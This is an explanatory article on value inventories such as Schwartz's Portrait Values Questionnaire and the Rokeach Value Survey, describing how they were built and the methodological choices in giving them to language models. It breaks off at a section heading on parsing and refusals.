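# Fixed value inventories for language models: how they are built, what they measure and what they omit

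## What a value inventory is and what it means to profile a model

A value inventory is a fixed list of values, such as security, power and benevolence, together with a set of questions and a rule that turns the answers into a score for each value. Psychologists built the best-known inventories for people, and social scientists use them to compare individuals, age groups and countries. Researchers now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same questions and publish the scores as a description of what each model values. A model's full set of scores is its value profile.

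A value inventory is easy to give to a language model, but the model's score is harder to interpret than a person's. When a person scores high on benevolence, a psychologist takes it as a sign of a lasting motive. A model's score is based on its replies to prompts, and how much we can infer from them depends on what a value is and on what causes the model to answer as it does.

### Values and their neighbours

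The psychologist Milton Rokeach proposed one of the field's standard definitions of a value in 1973. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports that Rokeach defined it as a lasting belief that one way of acting or one condition of life is better than its opposite, whether for oneself or for society. Courage and self-respect are both values in this sense. Such a belief works as a standard, so someone who values courage will judge both their own silence and a colleague's by it.

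Shalom Schwartz, whose theory now dominates the field, defines values in *Basic Human Values* as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide people's lives. "Trans-situational" means that a person who values security cares about it both when choosing a job and when choosing whom to vote for. "Varying in importance" matters most for measurement, because people rate nearly all values as at least mildly important and so differ mainly in how they rank them. The ranking becomes visible when two values conflict. In Schwartz's example, pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others.

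The two definitions differ slightly. The encyclopedia article *Social Values and Norms* treats values as the criteria by which people choose their goals, not as goals themselves. This definition is easier to apply to a language model, because a reader can check an answer against a standard without assuming that the model is pursuing a goal. Both fit under a wider definition, in which a value is a broad goal or standard, such as security or honesty, that guides judgments and choices across situations.

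Values are easily confused with preferences, attitudes and personality traits. A preference can be mere liking. *Social Values and Norms* contrasts a taste for vanilla over chocolate ice cream with a preference for fair over unfair rewards, and only the preference for fairness rests on a belief about what is desirable. An attitude is a judgment of a particular thing, such as skiing or immigration. It may express a value, or it may come only from enjoyment, as a liking for skiing can. A personality trait describes what someone is like, and Schwartz points out that people who value creativity are not always creative. People also give their values as reasons for their actions, whereas a trait, as Steinert notes, may explain an action but seldom justifies it.

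Moral rules are a kind of norm, as sociologists use the term. They mark conduct as allowed or forbidden, and they come with conditions. The rule against killing, for example, has exceptions for war and self-defence. The value behind that rule, human safety, has no list of exceptions but carries more or less weight against other values. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may be following a rule, so the refusal alone is poor evidence of how it ranks security against freedom in ordinary advice.

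Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, often skips these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The 79% figure is somewhat uncertain because the annotators agreed on whether a paper defined value only about three-quarters of the time. Treating preferences as values is a problem for anyone measuring values, because a rater who picks one of two answers may be rewarding honesty or may just like short paragraphs.

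### From a portrait to a score

An inventory consists of a list of values, a set of items, a response format and a scoring rule. An item is one question, statement, portrait or scenario whose answer counts toward the score of a value. For example, the 40-item form of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) covers ten values, and each item is a short portrait of a person. An item in this style might read, "She enjoys working out ideas for herself and prefers to do things her own way."

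Respondents rate how much like this person they are on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The portrait represents the value Schwartz calls self-direction without using the term. Schwartz wanted a questionnaire that would work with children from age 11 and with people whose schooling had not trained them in abstract thinking. The portraits also measure respondents' values without revealing that values are the topic.

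If the researcher codes the answer steps from 1 to 6 and a model answers "like me", the second-highest step, the item scores 5. If three other self-direction portraits score 6, 5 and 4, the model's self-direction score is the mean of the four, 5.0. Schwartz decided in advance which portraits count toward each value, and the number ranges from three for power to six for universalism. Researchers often also compute a centred score by subtracting the respondent's average over all items, so that the result shows only the value's priority relative to the others.

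*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) stresses that researchers infer a respondent's priorities from PVQ-type questionnaires and do not observe them. This is true even for people, but the inference has an extra gap with a model, which lacks the years of remembered choices that a person can compare with the portrait. A model may reply that it is an AI without personal goals and then choose "like me" anyway, and the researcher has to decide whether to score that as a 5 or treat it as a missing answer.

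### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it to predict enormous quantities of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they show the model sample dialogues, collect judgments from people or other models about which of its answers are better, and adjust it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Post-training changes questionnaire answers a great deal. A model fresh from pretraining may respond to a portrait by inventing another portrait, because that is how questionnaires continue, while a post-trained model usually answers as a helpful assistant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) describe a common hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many different speakers and post-training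 assembles the assistant from fragments of them.

The same model can still give different answers to the same item. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws from those probabilities at random, so "like me" on one run may become "somewhat like me" on the next. Answers can vary considerably even when the randomness is turned down. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times at a low-randomness setting on a task of matching emojis to tweets, and the models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries. The same models were consistent on mathematics problems. Value items resemble the emoji task more than the mathematics because several answers are defensible, though choosing an emoji is hardly a value judgment and both models are now old.

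The wording around an item also affects a model's answers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a test of eight models on 18 value dilemmas in Korean and English. Changing only the language flipped between two and six of each model's choices. Instructions can also change a model's choices, so *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing models' values, defines its unit of measurement as a language model plus its prompted persona. Claude 4 Sonnet prompted to follow Taoist principles therefore counts as a different respondent from Claude 4 Sonnet without that prompt.

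### Expressed values

These are reasons to use the modest term "expressed value", which means a value that a model's output states or shows, with no claim about an inner motive. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, and counted as values the normative considerations "stated or demonstrated in model responses". Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Values in the wild*, gives the example of a parent who asks for tips on looking after a new baby. The reply can stress caution and safety or convenience and practicality, and a reader can tell which from the text.

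Zhang, Chen and colleagues define a model's values more strictly, as a latent and stable structure of preferences behind its judgments. They argue that such a structure would explain why a model's answers vary between runs but stay around the same centre. This pattern is not enough to show that the structure exists, because a model with a fixed habit of agreeing, or of choosing the first option, would also produce answers with a stable centre.

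Chetvergov and colleagues gave GLM-4.7 one situation in three formats. When it rated possible replies one at a time, it gave the highest score to one about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between replies in pairs, a different one won all eight comparisons. When it wrote freely, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. If one settled order of priorities lies behind all three results, no single format was enough to find it. Calling values "expressed" leaves open whether such an order exists, and a researcher who finds evidence of one can make the stronger claim later.

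### Who profiles models, and for what

Some profiles compare models with one another. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that put two values in conflict. In one request, a user preparing for a board meeting wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Across the replies of twelve models, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok leaned toward efficiency. Newer models have replaced all twelve, so the ranking is out of date, but a firm choosing an assistant for its customers still has reason to care about such differences.

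Developers have their own reason to profile a model, since training may not produce the values they intended. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's long account of the values it intends its model to have. In a statement reproduced in Big Medium's *What are the "values" of AI?*, Anthropic concedes that it cannot be certain a model will stick to the values its training aimed at. Both developers and outsiders can compare a profile with the stated aims, provided that somebody first translates those aims into the inventory's terms.

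Minder and colleagues used value profiles to judge a training method. They wrote their own constitution and inserted short first-person reflections based on it into the pretraining text of small models. They then tested the models on dilemmas, such as one in which an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It must either report them, which counts toward truthfulness, or hide them so that patients keep the drug, which counts toward care. The researchers used many such choices to rank 16 values. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest, which was closer to what the constitution called for. Learning and creativity came first in models that received the reflections only at the end of pretraining or never, even though all the models had the same post-training. A target profile can also guide the work from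 the outset. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measure how far a model is from a desired profile, then choose the least resource-intensive intervention likely to close the gap, which may be only a change of prompt.

The same group compared models with human populations by placing 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in one space of ten Schwartz values. Most models lay farther from their nearest country than the two most distant countries lay from each other. The group also reports that many models vary less than any nation does. This comparison is less reliable because the spread within a nation comes from different people, while a model is one respondent asked repeatedly, and one person who took the survey many times would also show little variation.

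### Reliability, construct validity and coverage

All of these uses require sound scores. One part of soundness is reliability, the extent to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same score. If a model's benevolence score drops from 5.2 to 4.1 when a researcher shuffles the portraits, a half-point lead over a rival model is too small to show a real difference between them.

Construct validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. If a model always answers "very much like me" to all 40 portraits, its scores are perfectly repeatable but contain no information about its priorities. For people, the best evidence of validity comes from outside the questionnaire. Schwartz describes a money-sharing game with 90 participants in Israel. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice, compared with 35% to 43% in the other groups.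 The sample is small and the evidence is correlational, but it links benevolence scores to behavior. This evidence doesn't carry over to models, so a model's benevolence score needs separate support.

Coverage is how fully an inventory's dimensions, the separate lines of variation it scores, include the values that matter for the respondent and the purpose. Schwartz grants that no test can definitively show a list to be complete. In the closest thing to such a test, researchers in 18 countries added items for locally important values that they thought the list might lack. The added items correlated as expected with the ten existing values, and no eleventh emerged. This is decent evidence about people, but the samples included no language models, whose role of answering strangers' questions may make other values important.

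Coverage can fail because a value is not on the list. For example, none of Schwartz's ten values has as its central goal the accuracy of what one tells others, so an assistant that reliably admits when it does not know something and one that bluffs could get identical profiles. A missing value can also distort the measurement of another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had a model freely name the values in each reply, then matched each name to the closest of 26 categories. A procedure like this counts a value that has no category of its own under the nearest one, which inflates that category's count.

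Coverage also fails when the list includes a value but merges it into a category too broad to show it. Schwartz's universalism combines concern for the welfare of all people with concern for nature. Imagine six universalism portraits, three about people and three about nature. A respondent who rates the portraits about people 6 and those about nature 2 averages 4, and so does a respondent with the opposite ratings. The two would disagree about a dam that provides cheap power but floods a valley, yet their universalism scores are the same. Real respondents separate the two concerns. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, report that valuing the environment is more closely associated with pro-environmental attitudes than valuing other people is. The working paper *Schwartz’s Theory of Human Values* proposes separate PVQ scores for social equality and preservation of nature,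 among others, on the ground that narrower scores predict better.

If a researcher has kept the answers to each item, they can often recover a value that the inventory merged with another. Scoring the nature portraits separately, for example, reveals a difference that the combined score hid. If the inventory has no items for a value, there are no answers to rescore, and someone has to notice the gap before a question can be written to fill it.

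## How lists of human values are built

The people who draw up a list of values decide what the inventory can measure, usually long before the first respondent sees a question, so gaps in the inventory come from their choices. Psychologists have mostly started from a theory of what people need or from the value words in a language. Researchers who study language models have more often merged older lists, and one recent team started from official documents.

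### Rokeach's 36 values

Rokeach's Value Survey of 1973 contains two lists of 18 values, and respondents rank each list from most to least important. The first list contains terminal values, which are conditions of life worth reaching, such as a world at peace, family security and salvation. The second contains instrumental values, which are ways of behaving, such as being honest, obedient or imaginative.

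Rokeach gathered candidate values from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, as Schwartz recounts in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994). He then narrowed them to values that differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible with one another. Cheng and Fleischmann (2010), in *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values*, call the selection largely intuitive. Rokeach defined values and distinguished ends from means, but he had no theory of what kinds of values exist, so he could not tell when the list was complete. He admitted that he could not yet claim it was comprehensive or universal.

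Rokeach later concluded that the 36 values were unlikely to reduce to a smaller number of factors. His preference for uncorrelated items probably explains part of that result, because factors summarize items that correlate. It also left a single item for each value, so if a respondent misunderstands "salvation", no other answer can correct the score.

The distinction between terminal and instrumental values has not held up well. Schwartz cites a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 89 values, including 16 that appeared both as a noun and as an adjective ("honesty" and "honest" would be such a pair). The two wordings received nearly the same ratings and correlated with other answers in nearly the same way. Partly for this reason, Schwartz dropped the distinction and defined all values as goals.

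### Schwartz's ten values and their circle

Schwartz at first drew heavily on Rokeach's lists (de Wet and colleagues, 2022), but he wanted to know which kinds of values there are. He started from three requirements that every person and society must manage: bodily needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. To pursue these together, people need goals they can put into words, and Schwartz takes values to be those goals. In a 2022 restatement of the theory, he still gives the three requirements as the reason to expect the same values everywhere.

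Conformity, for example, comes from coordination and group survival, since people who live together have to hold back impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the body's need for mastery and from the need for some independence in dealing with others. The argument makes each value plausible, but it does not determine how many there should be. *Toward a Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (Schwartz and Bilsky, 1987) derived eight domains from the same three requirements, which did not include tradition or stimulation. Schwartz's list had ten values by 1994, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) has nineteen. The table shows how the later versions fit together.

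| Value in the 1994 version | Central goal | Requirements behind it | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Body, coordination | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Body | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Body | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Coordination, group | Achievement |
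| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Coordination, group | Dominance; resources; face |
| Security | Safety and stability | Body, coordination, group | Personal security; societal security |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Coordination, group | Conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Group | Tradition; humility |
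| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Body, coordination, group | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Body, group | Societal concern; nature; tolerance |

Schwartz distinguishes values by the motive behind them. He counts "honest" and "helpful" under benevolence because he thinks both serve the welfare of people close to oneself. A researcher who sorted values by the conduct they regulate might put truthful speech in one category and practical help in another, which would give honesty its own score. Sorting by motive therefore strongly affects what a Schwartz profile can show, including a profile of a language model.

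Schwartz also used the motives to order the values. He reasoned that some goals are hard to pursue together. Accepting the customs of one's ancestors, for instance, gets in the way of seeking novelty, so tradition and stimulation conflict. Other goals support each other. Power and achievement, for example, both involve standing above other people. He arranged the ten values on a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. Starting from self-direction, the order around the circle is universalism, benevolence, conformity together with tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation.

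Two axes summarize the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

The circle lets a researcher make predictions about all ten values at once, which a list of unrelated values would not allow. People who rate stimulation highly tend to take up new practices early, and Schwartz gave the internet as an example. Hedonism and self-direction, which sit next to stimulation on the circle, are also associated with early adoption, while conformity, tradition and security are associated with reluctance.

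Schwartz always described the circle of values as continuous. He and his colleagues compare it to the circle of colors, which people divide into red, orange and yellow although each shades into the next. On this view, dividing the circle into ten values is a matter of convenience, and a researcher may also divide it into four or nineteen.

To test the arrangement, Schwartz collected answers from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most of the samples were schoolteachers or university students. For each sample, a computer program mapped 56 value items by their correlations, placing two items close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. Schwartz then looked for ten regions on the map. A region counted as evidence for a value if he had assigned at least 70% of the items in it to that value beforehand.

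All ten values had their own regions in 29% of the samples. In 39%, eight had their own regions and the other two were mixed together. The axis from openness to conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence in 94. The two axes therefore have firmer support than the ten values. Analysts who knew the theory drew the boundaries on the maps, which probably made the fit look somewhat better than it would have in a blind analysis.

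Schwartz also used the maps to check whether his list was complete. When he removed the items for a quarter of the circle and redrew a map, an empty area appeared where they had been. The full maps had no large empty areas, and he took this as a sign that no major motive was missing. The test can detect a missing value that belongs on the circle, but not one that varies independently of both axes. Such a value would need a third dimension, so leaving it out would not create a gap in a two-dimensional map.

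### From value words to portraits

Schwartz's theory names ten values, but respondents rate more specific items. For his first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), he chose more items for broad values than for narrow ones, so universalism had eight and hedonism two. He preferred items with one clear motive but included a few with several, such as self-respect, because many cultures consider them important. He added four more items to test for an eleventh value, spirituality, which he rejected because it formed a region in only 42% of samples.

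Respondents to Schwartz's survey rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 for supreme importance to 0 for no importance, with −1 for values they oppose. Schwartz chose ratings over Rokeach's rankings because people can consider two values equally important and cannot use a ranking to show that they oppose one. Ratings also let a researcher add items without affecting the answers to the others. Some people rate nearly everything highly, so Schwartz had respondents first pick their most and least important values as reference points for rating the rest.

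Schwartz used only 46 of the items to calculate scores, choosing ones whose position on the maps was similar across countries. He left out "healthy" and "self-respect" because their neighbors on the map changed too much from country to country. People can therefore rate an excluded value as very important without affecting their profile.

The SVS was too long for a general survey. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz explains how he replaced it with the PVQ's portraits. He wrote some portraits directly from the definitions of the ten values. For others he paraphrased an SVS item, so that "protecting the environment" became "He strongly believes that people should care for nature." For a third group he made an abstract word concrete, so that "pleasure" became a description of a person who thinks it important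 to do pleasurable things. He simplified the language until children in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every portrait.

Respondents rate how much the person in the portrait is like them. Schwartz chose this direction because he feared that asking how much they are like the person would make them think of their many other characteristics and overlook the one value they shared with the portrait.

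The two instruments agree only in part. When Schwartz gave both to Israeli students, the correlation between SVS and PVQ scores was 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power and 0.44 for conformity. Both instruments are based on the same theory, so much of the difference must come from the items, the form of the question and ordinary measurement error. Changing the items can also remove content. The SVS includes "honest" among its five benevolence items, but the four benevolence portraits in the 40-item PVQ cover only helping, responding to needs, forgiving and loyalty.

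### From ten values to nineteen

In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues asked whether each of the ten values should be split. They looked for separate ideas in each value's definition and checked whether existing items covered them. They then examined 344 maps from 83 countries, along with four studies that had used confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, researchers state in advance which items belong together and test how well that grouping fits the correlations between items.

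Self-direction was easy to split because items about having one's own ideas separated from items about making one's own decisions in nearly every analysis. Stimulation remained a single value, even though its definition mentions excitement, novelty and challenge, because its three items lay close together on the maps. Humility was unexpected because the definition of tradition did not mention it, but two of the tradition items in each questionnaire described modest people who accept their lot, and these items tended to form their own group. Two other values were added with weaker support: tolerance, which had too few items for a fair test, and dependability, which had appeared only on the SVS maps.

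The group wanted narrower values partly because the old scales covered a broad idea with a few varied items. Such items correlate weakly with one another, which lowers reliability. The new questionnaire has three similar items for each value, 57 in all. The group tested it on 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two-thirds of them students. Confirmatory factor analysis supported treating all nineteen values as distinct, and the maps largely reproduced the predicted order.

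Measuring narrower values separately can also reveal differences that a single score for a broad value, such as security, would hide. Schwartz and colleagues describe research in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued the stability of society were much more likely to expect immigration to have bad consequences, while valuing one's own safety made no difference.

### From the words of a language

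The lexical approach starts from a dictionary rather than a theory. It assumes that people invent words for the distinctions that matter to them, so a language should have words for most of the values its speakers recognize. Researchers collect words that name values, remove rare words and near-duplicates, and have people rate how important each remaining word is to them. They then use factor analysis, or the related principal component analysis, to group words whose ratings correlate, and name each group after what its words have in common.

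Suppose the list contains "kindness", "helpfulness" and "generosity", and the ratings of each pair correlate at 0.6. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most from person to person. If each word's ratings have a variance of 1, the best sum of these three has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. One dimension therefore accounts for 2.2 of the total variance of 3, or 73%, and the researchers might call it benevolence.

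If the list also contained "punctuality", and it correlated with no other word, it would form a component with a variance of 1, the same as a single word. Researchers commonly discard components of that size, so punctuality would disappear from the result even though every respondent rated it. If "promptness" and "timeliness" were on the list too, and the three words correlated with one another as strongly as the kindness words do, punctuality would become a dimension as strong as benevolence.

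Aavik and Allik did a study of this kind in Estonian in 2002. They reduced their list to 78 value words, collected self-ratings and found six components, which they named benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization. People who rated one component highly tended to rate the others highly too. This may mean that some people care more about values in general, or only that some people give higher ratings.

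The Estonian dimensions matched Schwartz's values loosely. They correlated moderately with SVS scores, and each was related to several of the ten values. Broadmindedness, for example, was a separate dimension in Estonian, while Schwartz treats "broad-minded" as one item under universalism. The Estonian data did contain the same two broad axes as Schwartz's model. This is fairly good evidence for the axes, since Aavik and Allik did not start from Schwartz's list, but it is weaker evidence for any particular set of narrower values.

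In the lexical approach, pruning the word list is the decisive step. Removing near-duplicates saves respondents' time, but it also determines which values have enough words left to form a dimension. The source of the words also affects this, and some researchers now take them from text written by language models.

### Merging existing lists

Psychologists had produced dozens of inventories by the time computer scientists became interested in values, and combining them seemed like a way to avoid any single author's blind spots. Cheng and Fleischmann wanted a list that people could use to label the values in a text, such as testimony at a public hearing. They compared twelve inventories, including Rokeach's, the SVS, several for managers, one for consumer research and one for technology design. They quote Hofstede's complaint that "each author has made his or her own subjective selection" from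 an unknown universe of values.

The comparison produced 48 concepts, and the two authors kept those that appeared in at least five of the twelve inventories. Sixteen concepts qualified: freedom, helpfulness, accomplishment, honesty, self-respect, intelligence, broad-mindedness, creativity, equality, responsibility, social order, wealth, competence, justice, security and spirituality. This rule excluded obedience, which appeared in four inventories, as well as privacy and trust.

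The inventories counted under the rule of five are not independent. The consumer inventory took many of its nine values from Rokeach's terminal list, and Schwartz had also borrowed from Rokeach, so Rokeach's largely intuitive choices could count three times. The outcome also depends on how the authors matched words. Competence reached five only because they placed one inventory's "organizational responsibility" there instead of under responsibility, reasoning that the inventory's authors meant reducing waste and raising efficiency.

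*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) merged lists for a similar purpose but kept much more detail. Its taxonomy was built to label the values people appeal to when they argue for or against a policy. It groups 54 specific values into 20 categories, and those categories into Schwartz's broader divisions. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* (Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert, 2025), the 54 values come largely from the nineteen-value theory, with additions from Rokeach's survey, the Life Values Inventory (a questionnaire for counseling) and the World Values Survey.

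Nineteen of the 20 categories are the values of the 2012 theory. The twentieth is objectivity, which Kiesel and colleagues added under universalism. They may have needed it for "logical" in Rokeach's list and "objective analysis" in the Life Values Inventory, neither of which fits comfortably under any of the nineteen. Merging the lists therefore added a value that is clearly relevant to a system that answers factual questions. But because objectivity sits under universalism, anyone who adds up the universalism categories will mix it with concern for equality and for nature.

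Three annotators labeled each of 5,270 arguments with the 54 values. About 95% of the arguments came from the United States and the rest from Africa, China and India, so the collection provides only weak evidence of whether the taxonomy suits arguments from other countries.

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) went furthest in the opposite direction from Cheng and Fleischmann, discarding very little in *ValueBench*. They pooled 44 psychological inventories with a total of 453 dimensions. They took each inventory's items, any definitions, and any statement that one dimension was part of another or opposed to it. They rewrote every item as a first-person statement and marked whether agreeing with it counted for or against its dimension. Researchers can measure a model on all 453 dimensions or any subset.

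Many of the 453 entries in ValueBench are not values in the sense of broad goals or standards. Ren and colleagues included personality traits, such as sociability and liveliness, and social axioms, which are general beliefs about how the world works. One such axiom is that fate determines what happens, which a person may believe without wanting fate to rule their life. The total also overstates the variety, since two versions of a questionnaire on the need for clear answers measure the same five dimensions. The contents of ValueBench depended mainly on which inventories Ren and colleagues chose, and they could not include a value that no psychologist had yet turned into a questionnaire.

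### From official documents

A team at Tianjin University took its values from public authorities. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *ABench*, wanted to test whether models uphold Chinese values when a user tries to talk them out of it. They worked from official frameworks and sociological literature and settled on 16 core values under three headings:

- Social order covers human rights, freedom, democracy, equality, integrity, the rule of law and justice.
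- Survival guarantee covers security, peace, health and environmental protection.
- Civilization progress covers development, civility, benevolence, dedication and harmony.

Nine of the 16, including harmony, dedication and the rule of law, are also on the Chinese government's list of 12 core socialist values.

Yang and colleagues then divided the core values from the top down. They split harmony into harmony of body and mind and harmony between people, and development into individual and social development. Some branches go down four levels, giving 158 derived values in all. Experts wrote 2,895 questions to cover these values, and about 62% of the questions concern social order. The divisions reflect the team's judgment of what each value contains. Schwartz and colleagues checked their splits against the correlations in people's answers, but Yang and colleagues present no such evidence that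 the 158 values are distinct.

An official list is useful to a developer or regulator that wants to test whether a model upholds certain principles, whatever psychologists think of the list. But governments publish the values they approve of. Schwartz's ten values include power and hedonism, which people pursue although few official documents recommend them. A model could express either one strongly without any of the 16 core values measuring it directly.

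The scoring has the same slant. Experts wrote a reference answer with a firm stance for each question, and another language model grades replies from 0 to 100 against criteria based on that answer. A model that scores high on both freedom and security has defended both well, but the scores do not show which it would give up for the other. Schwartz's instruments try to measure that order of priority. The choice of documents determines which values a model can be scored on, and the experts' answers determine what counts as respecting those values.

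### Instruments that measure something nearby

Researchers who study language models often use three well-known instruments alongside value inventories. Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, describes the grounds on which people call an act right or wrong. Its original questionnaire covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Several of these overlap with Schwartz's values, but the theory does not cover ambition or love of adventure, because most people do not regard these as moral matters.

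The World Values Survey asks about religion, politics, family and work. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used such answers to place countries on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. His shorter measure of materialism asks respondents to choose among goals for their country, such as fighting rising prices or protecting freedom of speech. Schwartz objects that the answers depend too much on current events. He cites a study in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" considerably changed how many people counted as materialists. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high.

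Hofstede's dimensions describe national cultures. He derived four of them, including individualism and power distance, from surveys of IBM employees across 53 countries and regions, and most of the questions are about work. Schwartz notes that these dimensions distinguish nations rather than individuals. Two answers can be correlated across national averages and still be unrelated among the people within each country. Cheng and Fleischmann left out Hofstede's and Inglehart's dimensions as too general for labeling specific values. Ren and colleagues included Hofstede's questionnaire in ValueBench and reported low scores on uncertainty avoidance for all six models they tested. A model is closer to a single respondent than to a nation, so its score does not show where it would rank among Hofstede's countries.

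## Giving a value questionnaire to a model and scoring the answers

The PVQ-RR, the revised form of the PVQ, measures Schwartz's nineteen values with 57 portraits. A researcher who gives it to a language model has to make four decisions, each of which can change the resulting value profile: who is answering, what counts as an answer, how to present the questions and how many times to ask them. The first two are already settled when a person fills in the questionnaire.

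### Wording the portraits

The PVQ-RR has a men's version and a women's version, and neither fits a model. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models the men's version in half of the runs and the women's version in the other half. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) used portraits that refer to the person described as "they".

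Deciding whom "you" refers to is harder. Rozen and colleagues' plainest prompt kept the question written for humans, which asks how much the person described "is like you". Hadar-Shoval and colleagues assumed that a model has no values of its own to report. They told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each portrait matched the style "the creators wanted you to have". A high benevolence score from the first prompt is therefore a model's description of itself, while one from the second is closer to a guess about what its creators intended. Rozen and colleagues also used prompts that told the model to answer as a person with a particular name, occupation or leading value, and the resulting profiles describe those characters.

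Researchers who want to compare a model with people have a reason to keep the original wording. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey, a shorter form of the questionnaire. They kept the interviewer's request to "listen to each description", even though the model reads text, and added only a line asking for a whole number and explaining the two ends of the scale.

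On the PVQ-RR, 6 means "very much like me", while in the European Social Survey, 1 does. A researcher who overlooks this will invert the profile. The PVQ-RR scale also has two options for being unlike the person described and four for being like them. A model that always picks one of the two middle options, "a little like me" or "somewhat like me", therefore mildly endorses all nineteen values.

### One prompt or fifty-seven

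A researcher can put all 57 portraits into one prompt and ask for 57 numbers, or ask about each portrait in a new conversation. Repeating the questionnaire 20 times takes 20 prompts with the first method and 1,140 with the second.

The single prompt also lets earlier answers influence later ones, because the model processes its previous answers before producing the next. People filling in a paper form can also look back, so this may be closer to the human procedure. But a model that has written several 5s in a row may write another simply because rows of 5s tend to continue. To avoid such effects, Zhang and colleagues had the 106 models in their September 2026 study answer each survey question independently. The drawback is that the researcher has to assemble each profile from separate conversations, in which the model could not make its answers consistent with each other.

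Rozen and colleagues used the single prompt for their main runs. With two Llama models, they also presented the portraits one at a time, asking for an answer after each. The two methods differed significantly in how closely the resulting ranking of values matched the human one for the larger model with the plain prompt, but not for the smaller model when it was told to answer as a person with a given leading value. Neither method was consistently closer to the human ranking, but a researcher who switches between them partway through a study could mistake the effect of the switch for a difference between models.

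### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

Suppose that a model, shown a portrait of a helpful person, assigns a probability of 0.5 to answering 5, 0.3 to answering 6 and 0.2 to answering 4. Researchers have several ways to turn this into a score:

- They can set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to zero. The model then picks the likeliest answer, 5, nearly every time.
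- They can leave some randomness in, ask 20 times and average the answers. The result will be near 5.1.
- They can ask 20 times and keep the most frequent answer, which will probably be 5.
- They can read the probabilities directly and compute the expected answer: 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.1.

Zhang and colleagues weighted answers by their probabilities. This method avoids sampling the same prompt repeatedly, but some commercial services do not provide the probabilities. It is also more complicated when a model reasons before it answers, because different lines of reasoning can lead to different probabilities.

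Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times at a temperature of 0 and another 300 times at 0.7. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues left the settings at their defaults, gave each model the full questionnaire ten times in separate browser tabs and averaged the results. Wightman and colleagues asked every question 20 times and kept the majority answer. A majority vote can hide a split. A model that answers 5 on eleven runs and 1 on the other nine gets a 5, although its mean is 3.2. This was a concern for some of the models Wightman and colleagues tested. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer on every run for 15% of the questions, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.6.

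Letting a model reason before it answers seems to change its scores slightly on average. Rozen and colleagues told the models not to explain their answers. Zhang and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed the instruction "Let's think step by step". On a scale from 0 to 1, reasoning raised the score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, the largest increases among the ten values, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. Many current models reason by default, so even a small shift matters when comparing their profiles with those of older models.

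### Parsing and refusals

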